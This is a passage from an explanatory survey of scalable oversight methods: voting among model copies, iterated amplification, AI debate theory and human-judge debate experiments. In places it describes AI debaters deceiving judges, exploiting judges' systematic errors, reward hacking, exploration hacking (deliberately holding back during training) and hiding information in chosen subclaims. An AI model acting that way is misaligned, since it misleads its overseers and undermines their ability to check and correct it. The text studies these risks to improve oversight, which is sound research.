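| Ask one copy | 95% | 60% |
| Majority of three copies | 99.3% | 93% |
| Majority of five copies | 99.9% | 99% |
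| Keep asking until one answer leads by three votes | 99.99% | 99.9% |

The last method takes only about 3.3 votes per sub-question on average, because it spends extra votes only where copies disagree. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. If each copy is right with probability p, and the wrong copies all give the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

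p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>)

where k is the required lead. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves. A model that got 1% of them wrong would be expected to fail after about a hundred, but the voting system completed the whole puzzle without an error, using fairly small models.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps. They also needed the right move to be the most likely answer at every step, because otherwise voting makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Copies of one model often share misconceptions. If a model gets 2% of sub-questions wrong every time, voting can't make its sub-answers more than 98% reliable, so the chance that all ten are right can't rise above about 82%. To reduce shared errors, the researchers discarded responses with warning signs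 such as faulty formatting, which suggested that the reasoning was also wrong.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) explains mathematically why splitting a task and cross-checking the parts keeps errors down, and finds the same structure in the Towers of Hanoi system. But its model covers only components that fail by giving no answer. It leaves out persuasive, confidently wrong messages, which a human supervisor has most reason to worry about.

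Checking can catch a shared error that voting misses, if the check doesn't rely on the same misconception. In one of the 2018 puzzles, the program in the person's role had to find the shortest route between two points in a network. It asked for the first stop on the route, then tested whether that stop was next to the starting point. If the answers were inconsistent, it returned a question mark instead of guessing. Ann could similarly add up the departments' budgets and compare the sum with the state total.

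### Early experiments on the loop and its parts

The main experiments date from 2018 to 2021, so they say more about how the method behaves than about what AI can do now.

Christiano and colleagues tested the full amplification loop on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model was given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and had to say where an item would end up after the rule was applied up to 63 times. To find where an item goes in 20 steps, a program split the question into where it goes in ten steps and where the resulting item goes in ten more. Amplification solved all five kinds of puzzle nearly as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, though it took about twice as much computation per question. It used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

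Errors built up, but slowly. With help, the model was slightly less accurate on one level of question than it had been alone on the level below, because each answer relied on several easier ones. A program did all the splitting, so the experiment could not show whether people can split real questions, as its researchers acknowledged.

Ought studied factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex intellectual work even if each member sees only a small piece of it. In one experiment, which used people and no machine learning (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how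 likely it was to hold. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

When judges saw only the claim, they did no better than chance. When the researchers split the full case among them, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. That figure is inflated, because the researchers chose the pass mark and the way of combining judges' answers after seeing the data. Under two other settings they reported, accuracy was 59% and 55%, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how the researchers combined the answers.

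In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split novels into passages, had a version of GPT-3 summarise each one, and then had it summarise the summaries until one remained. People trained the model by writing summaries and comparing its attempts. They judged each attempt only against the text the model had been given, so they never had to read a whole book. Without the split, each piece of training data would have cost over 50 times as much.

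In the final test, two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. A little over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, as human summaries sometimes did, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. The model's summaries of whole books also scored lower than its work on any individual step, because mistakes in the early summaries carried through to the last one. Wu and colleagues used a fixed rule to split the books and never trained a single model to summarize a book directly, so this was not the full loop either. They had to split the books partly because GPT-3 could read only about 1,500 words at a time, while today's models can read a whole novel at once.

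### Do recent models gain from splitting a question?

Amplification depends on the person and several copies together doing better than one copy alone. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar setup, without the person, in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*. They gave nine models 1,433 multi-step factual questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered from memory in three ways: directly, with all the sub-questions shown, or one sub-question at a time without seeing the original question. The researchers checked by hand how each question was divided into sub-questions, so a bad division could not explain a wrong answer.

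The table gives simple averages over the six sets of questions for six of the models. The last two columns show the change from the direct answer in percentage points.

| Model | Direct answer | All sub-questions together | One sub-question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | −3.0 | −3.3 |
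| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The weaker models gained a lot and the strongest gained nothing. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that strong models already work through the steps internally. If so, training GPT-5.1 on its own piecemeal answers to these questions would make it slightly worse. Strong models might still gain on questions too hard for them to answer alone, which are the ones amplification is for. The test covered only recall of facts, and its three strongest models have since been superseded.

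A small result in *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) suggests the same thing. On school-level maths problems, a model got 33% right when it answered immediately and 93% when it reasoned step by step. It also got 93% when made to plan the parts before solving them.

Splitting a question into parts can still help people check an answer. When a model's direct and piecemeal answers disagreed, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong. Madhwal and colleagues had models reply "I don't know" in those cases, and this picked out errors better than standard uncertainty measures. An overseer could use such disagreements to decide which answers need slow human attention.

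### Objections

Some thinking may not divide into parts that make sense on their own. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance, but the model that saw only that passage reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that chapter summaries would leave out the minor details through which resentment builds up. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models of very different sizes on five kinds of small task. On four of them, size made almost no difference once the work was split up. The fifth, naming a shape from its description, could not be split, and scores ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the largest. All the reported scores for that task are multiples of a ninth, so the test probably had few items.

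Christiano and colleagues reply that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something better to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so a task that a team of people couldn't divide among themselves may still be suitable. They also point out that organisations often outperform individuals, despite office politics and conflicting interests that copies of a model would not have. But members of an organisation can usually read the whole file when something looks odd, whereas amplification has to work even when the file is too long for anyone to read.

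Each person may also see too little of an argument to notice what is wrong with it. One false claim in Ought's experiment was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats". The review made clear that they were immature adults, but only through remarks scattered across the text, so no short quotation could show it. Under one setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Ought suggested letting the opposing expert explain the problem in words, and using larger trees with simpler steps, but had not tested either. Debate has a related problem with obfuscated arguments, which are wrong although nobody can find the faulty step.

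The worry applies to the model's character as well as its answers. Christiano offered prizes for the best objections to his scheme. *Prize for probable problems* records a $5,000 award for a post by Wei Dai and the surrounding discussion about how hard it would be for a model to learn corrigibility (a willingness to accept human correction) from small pieces of work.

Finally, the trained model learns only to match the answers of the process it imitates, so it may reach them in another way. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because solving every part separately can be very inefficient. But a model trained on Ann's verdicts might learn that politicians' boasts are usually false, and answer "false" without considering the budget. It would match her on most questions but get the true boasts wrong. In the next round, the model would be Ann's assistant, so its errors would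 affect her new answers.

Engineers can look for such differences by running the full process on a random sample of new questions and comparing the results with the model's own answers. This will find common failures but can easily miss rare ones. If the model goes wrong on one question in a thousand, a sample of a hundred has about a 90% chance of containing no failures.

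## Why might debate between AIs lead a judge to the truth?

In a debate, two AIs argue against each other and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. This may lead the judge to the truth if lies are harder to defend than to expose, because the AI telling the truth would then usually win. Mathematical proofs support this for debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. With limited computing power, a false argument can contain a flaw that neither AI can find. A proof corrected in 2026 deals with this problem for arguments that don't depend on every step. Judges who make the same mistake every time remain a serious weakness.

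### The game

In amplification, Ann reached the right verdict on Romney's claim only because she thought to ask which measure people normally mean by a spending cut. Debate gives that job to an AI that gains by doing it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed these rules:

1. Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
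3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI told her the most useful truth.
4. One AI's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and engineers train both to win.

Suppose the first AI tells Ann that Romney's claim is false because spending rose by 24%. The second says the claim is true because spending fell slightly after inflation. When Ann did the research alone, she stopped at this point. In the debate, the first AI has a reason to add that an unqualified claim about cutting spending refers to dollars not adjusted for inflation, and the second AI loses if it has no good reply. The debate should end when the losing side doesn't expect another statement to change Ann's mind. Ann's certainty is a poor signal of when to stop, since she would have felt certain after the second statement too.

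The argument for debate depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may differ between settings. If the assumption holds, an AI does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent can easily win by refuting a lie. The rules let both AIs choose the same answer, so neither has to lie, although many experiments assign one AI the wrong answer.

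A debate can be short even when hundreds of considerations are relevant to the question, because it follows only one line of argument. If an AI makes five points and its opponent shows that one of them is false, the opponent should win. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where an amateur can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

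After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate. People would not have time to judge every training debate, so engineers could train another model to predict the judges' verdicts. Irving and colleagues expected this predictor to need less training data than the debaters because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

### Splitting a claim until one step is left

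Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the prime numbers in a range (whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves) to show how a debate can reduce a claim to a smaller one. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to check the whole range.

Suppose the first AI, the claimant, says there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. The second AI, the challenger, disputes the count. The claimant must now give a count for each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 19, so at least one is false. The challenger points to a false one, and the claimant has to split that half in turn.

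| Range in dispute | True count | Claimed count | How the claimant splits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 18 | 19 | 11 in 1–32 and 8 in 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 7 | 8 | 4 in 33–48 and 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 3 | 4 | 2 in 49–56 and 2 in 57–64 |
| 49–56 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 49–52 and 1 in 53–56 |
| 49–52 | 0 | 1 | 0 in 49–50 and 1 in 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 0 | 1 | 51 is prime and 52 is not |

The judge only has to check whether 51 is prime. It equals 3 × 17, so the claimant loses. If the claimant had given the correct total, 18, and split it honestly, the challenger would have had no false count to point to. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes about 20 rounds. The judge never counts the primes, but the challenger has to know the true count for every range that comes up.

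### The complexity result

Computer scientists classify problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They call a method efficient, or polynomial-time, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an efficient program and worked out which questions it could settle with different kinds of help.

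| Help the judge gets | Questions the judge can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those it can answer efficiently itself | P |
| One adviser proposes a solution | Those with solutions it can check efficiently | NP |
| One AI makes a proposal and another replies | Those in which some proposal survives every possible reply | Σ<sub>2</sub>P |
| Two AIs debate, with more rounds for longer questions | Those a computer could answer with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE |

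A single adviser is enough if the answer comes with something the judge can check. For example, an adviser who says that a large number isn't prime can name a factor, and the judge can do the division. But suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The adviser can name a good first move, but the judge would have to consider every reply to it, and every answer to each reply. In a debate, the other AI supplies the best reply it can find. The first AI can be sure of winning if

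∃x<sub>0</sub> ∀x<sub>1</sub> ∃x<sub>2</sub> … H(q, x<sub>0</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) = 1

where q is the question, the x's are the statements in order, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that the first AI wins. In words, there is an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, there is a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for the first AI.

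Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The result assumes that both AIs play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy still suggests that a judge's modest ability need not limit what a debate can settle.

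### The first experiment

Irving and colleagues tried debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six random pixels of the pen stroke, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two AIs saw the whole image. The honest one named the correct digit and the liar named another, then they took turns revealing six pixels in total to the judge. They chose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The judge then decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels.

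With six pixels, the honest AI won on 88.9% of the images. An image counted as a win only if the honest AI beat all nine possible lies, which is harder than winning a single choice between two digits. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% with random pixels to 85.2% with debate. The honest AI won less often when the liar didn't have to name a digit at the start and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. Under those rules, it won on 74.4% of images with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

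A search program, rather than a trained debater, chose each AI's moves. It tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so the experiment came close to testing ideal play. The experiment had no condition in which one honest AI chose all the pixels, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from having an opponent and how much from well-chosen evidence. Irving and colleagues also had people play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs. They reported that lying was extremely difficult, but the games were informal and they published no figures.

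### Flaws that neither side can find

The challenger in the prime-counting example always knew which half of the range had the false count. In other cases it may know only that the argument is wrong somewhere. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Somebody multiplies two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and asks whether the product is prime. Both AIs can tell that it isn't by running a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them.

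A dishonest claimant can still argue that the number is prime because nothing divides it. It only has to cover the candidates up to the number's square root, which include exactly one of its two factors. It splits these candidates into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The challenger knows that one of the ten claims is false but not which, so it has to guess a range. The claimant then splits that range into ten again. After six rounds, the challenger has only a one-in-a-million chance of having guessed right every time. The debate will almost always end with a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will side with the dishonest claimant.

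In this case the challenger could try to persuade the judge with the test, if the rules allowed it. Often there would be no such test. Suppose an AI gives Ann a 200-page reconciliation of the Massachusetts accounts, which concludes that spending fell in ordinary dollars. The opposing AI is sure from the published totals that the document contains a mistake, but can't find it. If Ann let an AI win just by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, an AI could use the same objection to defeat any long, correct argument.

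Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020. It had appeared in experiments without anybody planning it, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that debaters may often end up arguing this way. The PSPACE result doesn't cover the problem because it assumes AIs with unlimited computing power, which could always find the flaw.

### Two ways to protect the honest side

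*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which an honest AI arguing for the correct answer needs only a moderate amount of computing. Its strategy earns it a higher average reward than its opponent, even if the opponent has vastly more computing power.

In return, the claimant has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The false argument about factors would fail at once, because no computer could write out a check of every candidate. But a correct argument has to meet the same requirement, so an AI defending a large software change would have to document why every part works, even if its opponent questioned only one line.

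Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, lets the AIs split the argument as they go, so nobody has to write all of it out. It gives the challenger an easier job, which is to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator states probabilities for the subclaims.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
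4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

The prover gains if it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and gains more when the error is larger. Only the last round uses a human verdict. Earlier rounds are scored by comparing the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the next set of subclaims.

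For the product of two primes, the estimator can predict that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and give each range a 90% chance of containing none. This implies that the prover's overall claim is false. To gain much, the prover would have to pick a range where 90% is badly wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. It will probably pick a range without a factor, where the estimate is only ten percentage points too low. After another split into ten, the error is about one point. The prover therefore gains very little from a flaw it can't locate.

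Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that can compete successfully in this way with a limited amount of extra computation. The bound on that extra computation includes a factor of 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so in practice the prover would have to split its argument into only a few pieces at a time.

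An estimator could also unfairly express a little doubt about every step of a correct argument. To rule this out, the proof requires the argument to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, even if the errors are related.

For example, suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. The conclusion that most studies support the drug would be false only if at least ten of those 40 were wrong. If each of the 40 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is 0.4, so the chance that ten or more are wrong is at most 4%. This argument has ρ = 4. In a proof with 40 steps that must all be right, a 1% doubt about each step could add up to a 40% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ = 40.

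Stability also affects how long training takes. A challenger that guesses among ten subclaims in each of six rounds would catch the flaw about once in a million debates. With ρ = 4, engineers would need on the order of 4<sup>6</sup>, or about 4,000, debates to get a useful signal.

A prover with a correct argument still loses if it can't find a stable way to split that argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because a dishonest prover still can't benefit from an unstable argument. They suggest leaving mathematical claims to software that checks formal proofs and using debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

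The guarantee is about average rewards, so the judge could still get individual debates wrong. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem incorrect, and the July 2026 version corrects it. How well the method works with real language models is still an open question.

### How much of the debate must the judge read?

Human time was the reason for wanting help in the first place. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how many bits, or single yes-or-no facts, a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. In their method, cross-examination, one AI writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. If there are s steps, it takes log<sub>2</sub> s bits to identify one of them. The judge then reads the result of that step and its two inputs, so the total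 is

log<sub>2</sub> s + 3

bits. This comes to about 23 bits for a computation of a million steps and 43 for a trillion. No method can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a question n bits long, the judge has to read at least log<sub>2</sub> n bits, which is about 20 for a question of a million bits. The paper gives 20 as the approximate cost for a question of that length however complex the problem is, but by its own formula the cost also rises slowly with the length of the computation.

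The result is encouraging, but the number of bits a judge reads is a poor measure of human effort. Ann might read one line of a budget in a second and need an hour to understand why it matters. The proof also gives the AIs unlimited computing power, so the challenger can always find the faulty step and obfuscated arguments can't arise. The paper leaves open whether the judge could still read so little with weaker debaters.

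### Judges who make the same mistake every time

The human judge can also be wrong about the last small step. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, treats the judge as a source of answers that the debate procedure can query. Asking the judge several times removes random errors but not systematic ones, so the procedure has to be safe despite the systematic ones.

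Debate can make a judge's systematic errors more damaging, because the AIs choose which step the judge sees. Suppose Ann, the judge, is right about 99% of small steps and always wrong about the other 1%. If she saw steps at random, she would be right 99% of the time. But a dishonest AI that could steer every debate to the other 1% would always win.

Similarly, in the digit experiment, the judge's mistakes were spread fairly widely over the digits when it saw random pixels, but in the debates the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the AIs could reveal only pixels that were part of the stroke. The honest AI could not show the judge a gap where an 8 would have had ink.

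Voudouris (2026) proposed juries of several human judges in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on this weakness. As with voting among copies of a model, this helps only if the jurors' mistakes are largely independent. If most people share a misconception about a question, each juror might have only a 20% chance of being right, and a majority of three would be right about 10% of the time. A larger jury would do even worse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in panels of copies of one AI model. When most copies held a false belief, majority voting preserved it, and adding copies didn't help.

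*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) cites evidence that irrelevant numbers and hindsight influence even trained judges. Training could teach debaters to look for such weaknesses. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), debaters trained with current methods will learn to exploit the judge unless engineers restrict them. In the paper's experiments, limiting the length of statements prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake.

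Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. They thought debate would work once judges were good enough, but they didn't know whether people are.

### How debate differs from amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification. In theory, debate and amplification can settle the same questions, because the complexity class PSPACE describes both games of limited length and questions that people split into sub-questions to a limited depth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) also points out that both methods reduce a difficult question to pieces that a person can manage.

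In amplification, a person has to think of the right sub-questions, whereas in debate they only have to judge the arguments, because the opposing AI has to find the weak point. This is a great advantage when there are too many possible sub-questions. To find the best of a thousand holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, amplification needs a tree of comparisons about ten levels deep. In a debate, one AI names a destination, and the other wins if it can name a better one.

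Debate has the disadvantage of rewarding an AI for convincing the judge. In amplification, the model only learns to predict the person's answer, so it gains nothing by persuading her. Irving and colleagues admit that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both AIs for being honest, but the judge can't recognise honesty in advance, so the AIs could agree on a lie and share the reward.

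Engineers could combine debate and amplification, for instance by training a model to ask the sub-questions most likely to expose inconsistent answers. But amplification is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments. Ann could combine ten plausible answers without noticing that one was false, and she would have no opponent to point it out.

### What else has to be true for debate to make an AI safe

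A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI trained through debate. The intended use is automated research on AI alignment inside an organisation, by a system that is not extremely superhuman. The argument needs debate to give a trustworthy training signal. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, summarise it, it also depends on assumptions about obfuscated arguments and about how training goes. Together with the conditions that Buhl and colleagues and Irving set out in their posts, the main requirements are:

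- The honest side has a workable answer to obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate offers one for stable arguments only.
- Training brings both AIs close to the best way of playing. Irving and colleagues describe how it might go round in circles instead. Both AIs become honest, lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts winning with lies again.
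- The AIs try a wide enough range of arguments during training. A model that never tries a certain kind of behaviour gets no reward or penalty for it, so training can't change it. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model holds back in this way.
- The procedure still gives safe results when human judges are systematically wrong about some questions.
- The setting can tolerate a small number of mistakes, and engineers keep training the AI while it is in use. They can then correct an AI that occasionally produces a misleading research result, but they could not undo a single disastrous action.

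In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a post about the paper, Buhl and colleagues say it is reasonable to treat alignment research inside an organisation as a setting of this kind if the computing environment is secure enough. The 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate adds that a debater could hide information in its choice of subclaims, a danger that none of these requirements covers.

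## Do people judge more accurately after an AI debate?

People usually judge somewhat more accurately after an AI debate than before it. In the two main experiments on factual claims, accuracy rose by 7 and 16 percentage points, though people still got 30% and 42% of the answers wrong. Accuracy did not improve when people listened to a single AI that was wrong half the time. In a third experiment, changing the rhetoric in one side's speeches moved verdicts about 9 points towards that side, whether or not it was right.

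### Early experiments with a hidden text

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one- and two-round debates on hard questions from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. According to Carro and colleagues, these debates did not make the judges more accurate.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, reported the first gain on a realistic task. Their main debaters were people, mostly students from New York University's debate team. Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. Two debaters argued for different answers and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or asked for more. The judge's score was

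log<sub>2</sub> p − 0.05t

where p is the final probability of the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who moved from 80% to 83% on the correct answer gained 0.053, just enough to pay for one more round.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer unopposed. The expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers added consultancy four months after the debates began, so they did not run the two side by side throughout. When GPT-4 replaced the debaters, they found no difference between debate and consultancy. They suggest GPT-4 may not yet have been good enough at arguing, or at deceiving.

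The study also found that in 46% of judges' mistakes in human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. In 52% of their mistakes in human consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence. More skilful experts should miss less in debates and obscure more in consultancies, which would widen debate's advantage over consultancy.

Khan and colleagues (2024) then ran debates between language models on QuALITY, also with consultancy as a baseline. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human judges in Khan's study reached up to 88% accuracy.

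The hidden text may account for much of these gains. The debaters see evidence that the judge cannot, which researchers call information asymmetry. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%, so almost any true fact about the story would have helped. One side always benefits from revealing the passages that support the right answer, and the judge knows that the quotations are real. She may be learning what the story says more than she is working out who argued better.

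Comparing debate with consultancy removes part of this problem, because the consultant could quote twice as much in each turn. But half the consultants were choosing quotations that would mislead, so the 10-point gap combines the benefit of hearing rebuttals with the benefit of having an honest person choose some of the evidence. Testing judges who saw only the quotations from both sides would help separate these two benefits. Kenton and colleagues (2024) and Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps less reliably when the judge is an AI and no text is hidden.

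### Debates about facts in the real world

Two later experiments used claims that a judge might already know something about. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States as judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed fact-checked claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work could still get this claim wrong. GPT-4o played both debaters, and the judges could question them over three rounds. The debaters had reference sources to cite, so they still had some information that the judges lacked.

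In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study that used less familiar topics in science and technology. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or funded research into them and gave up. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from one debate how to judge the next. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each of whom made three statements of up to 100 words. Participants answered the question before and after reading the debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

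The table shows accuracy in both experiments. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, show how often people gave up a correct answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

| Experiment | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 15% | 45% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 31% | 46% |
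| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 51.25% | 48.75% | 44% | 41% |

Debate did better than consultancy because people gave up far fewer right answers. It did not correct more wrong answers in either experiment. For example, if Ann correctly believes that Romney's claim is false, a lone adviser may talk her out of it, whereas in a debate one of the debaters defends her answer.

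The gain that Carro and colleagues found had a p-value of .028 after they corrected for running many tests. A p-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, and researchers usually look for a value below .05. The consultancy group's small decline had a corrected p-value of 1.0, so it is not evidence that consultancy does harm.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The 92 people in the debate group happened to start low, at 41.3%, while every other group started between 50% and 52%. Two of the other groups also read debates and answered again before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, and neither rise was significant after correction. Pooling all three groups gives a rise of about ten points, from about 48% to 59%. The pooled final accuracy is clearly better than chance, although the debate group's 57.6% is not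 clearly so on its own, given only 92 people.

Another 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a different claim in the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, which was not a statistically significant change (corrected p = 1.0). Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over, because this group was about as accurate after the debate as the people who answered the question debated. But the uncertainty interval for the difference between the two groups runs from about 15 percentage points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the benefit carries over to related questions.

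The task may also have made some lies unusually easy to expose. Carro and colleagues required each debater to stay consistent with a general position. In the debate about supersonic aircraft, the dishonest debater had to deny that reliable ones had ever existed, and its opponent could answer by mentioning Concorde. The researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them.

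### Do prior beliefs get in the way?

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy from 64% to 71% among people with mainstream views and from 62% to 69% among sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56% but raised the sceptics' from 59% to 64%. Accuracy was therefore 15 points higher after debate than after consultancy for the mainstream group and about 5 points higher for the sceptics, though the smaller gap could easily be due to chance. A direct test of whether debate's advantage depended on people's beliefs was inconclusive (p = .13).

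In the study by Carro and colleagues, participants who began with a false general belief about a topic improved from 20% to 44% accuracy after the debate, so they were still wrong more often than right. Those who began with a true belief improved from 62% to 70%. The first group had more room to improve, and neither change was significant on its own.

### When would one adviser be better than two debaters?

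Consultancy is a harsh baseline because the adviser is wrong half the time. Few people would keep using a real assistant with that record. The figures from Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how judges would do with a better one:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argues for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | the right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | the wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
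| Wrong | the right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | the wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

With the rows combined, judges' final accuracy was 84% when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If a consultant is right a fraction r of the time, expected accuracy is 84r + 37(1 − r) per cent, which reaches debate's 70% when r is about 0.7. By this estimate, people would do better with a single consultant than with a debate if the consultant were right on more than about 70% of questions. This assumes that people would respond to a reliable consultant as they did to this one, but they might well trust it more.

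Michael and colleagues chose the 50% rate to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't check what they are rating. A supervisor in that position doesn't know r, but with a debate she doesn't need to, because someone always argues for each answer.

People's accuracy after a debate can also be compared with the accuracy of AI models answering on their own, which is a high baseline on these tasks. Before reading any debate, the five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges correctly answered between 84% and 93% of questions like the supersonic-aircraft one. People answered about 59% correctly after reading a debate. For someone who only wanted the facts, asking a model would have been more reliable. But debate is meant for cases where nobody can tell whether the model's answer is honest, and experiments on known facts can only imitate those cases.

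### What happens to people's confidence

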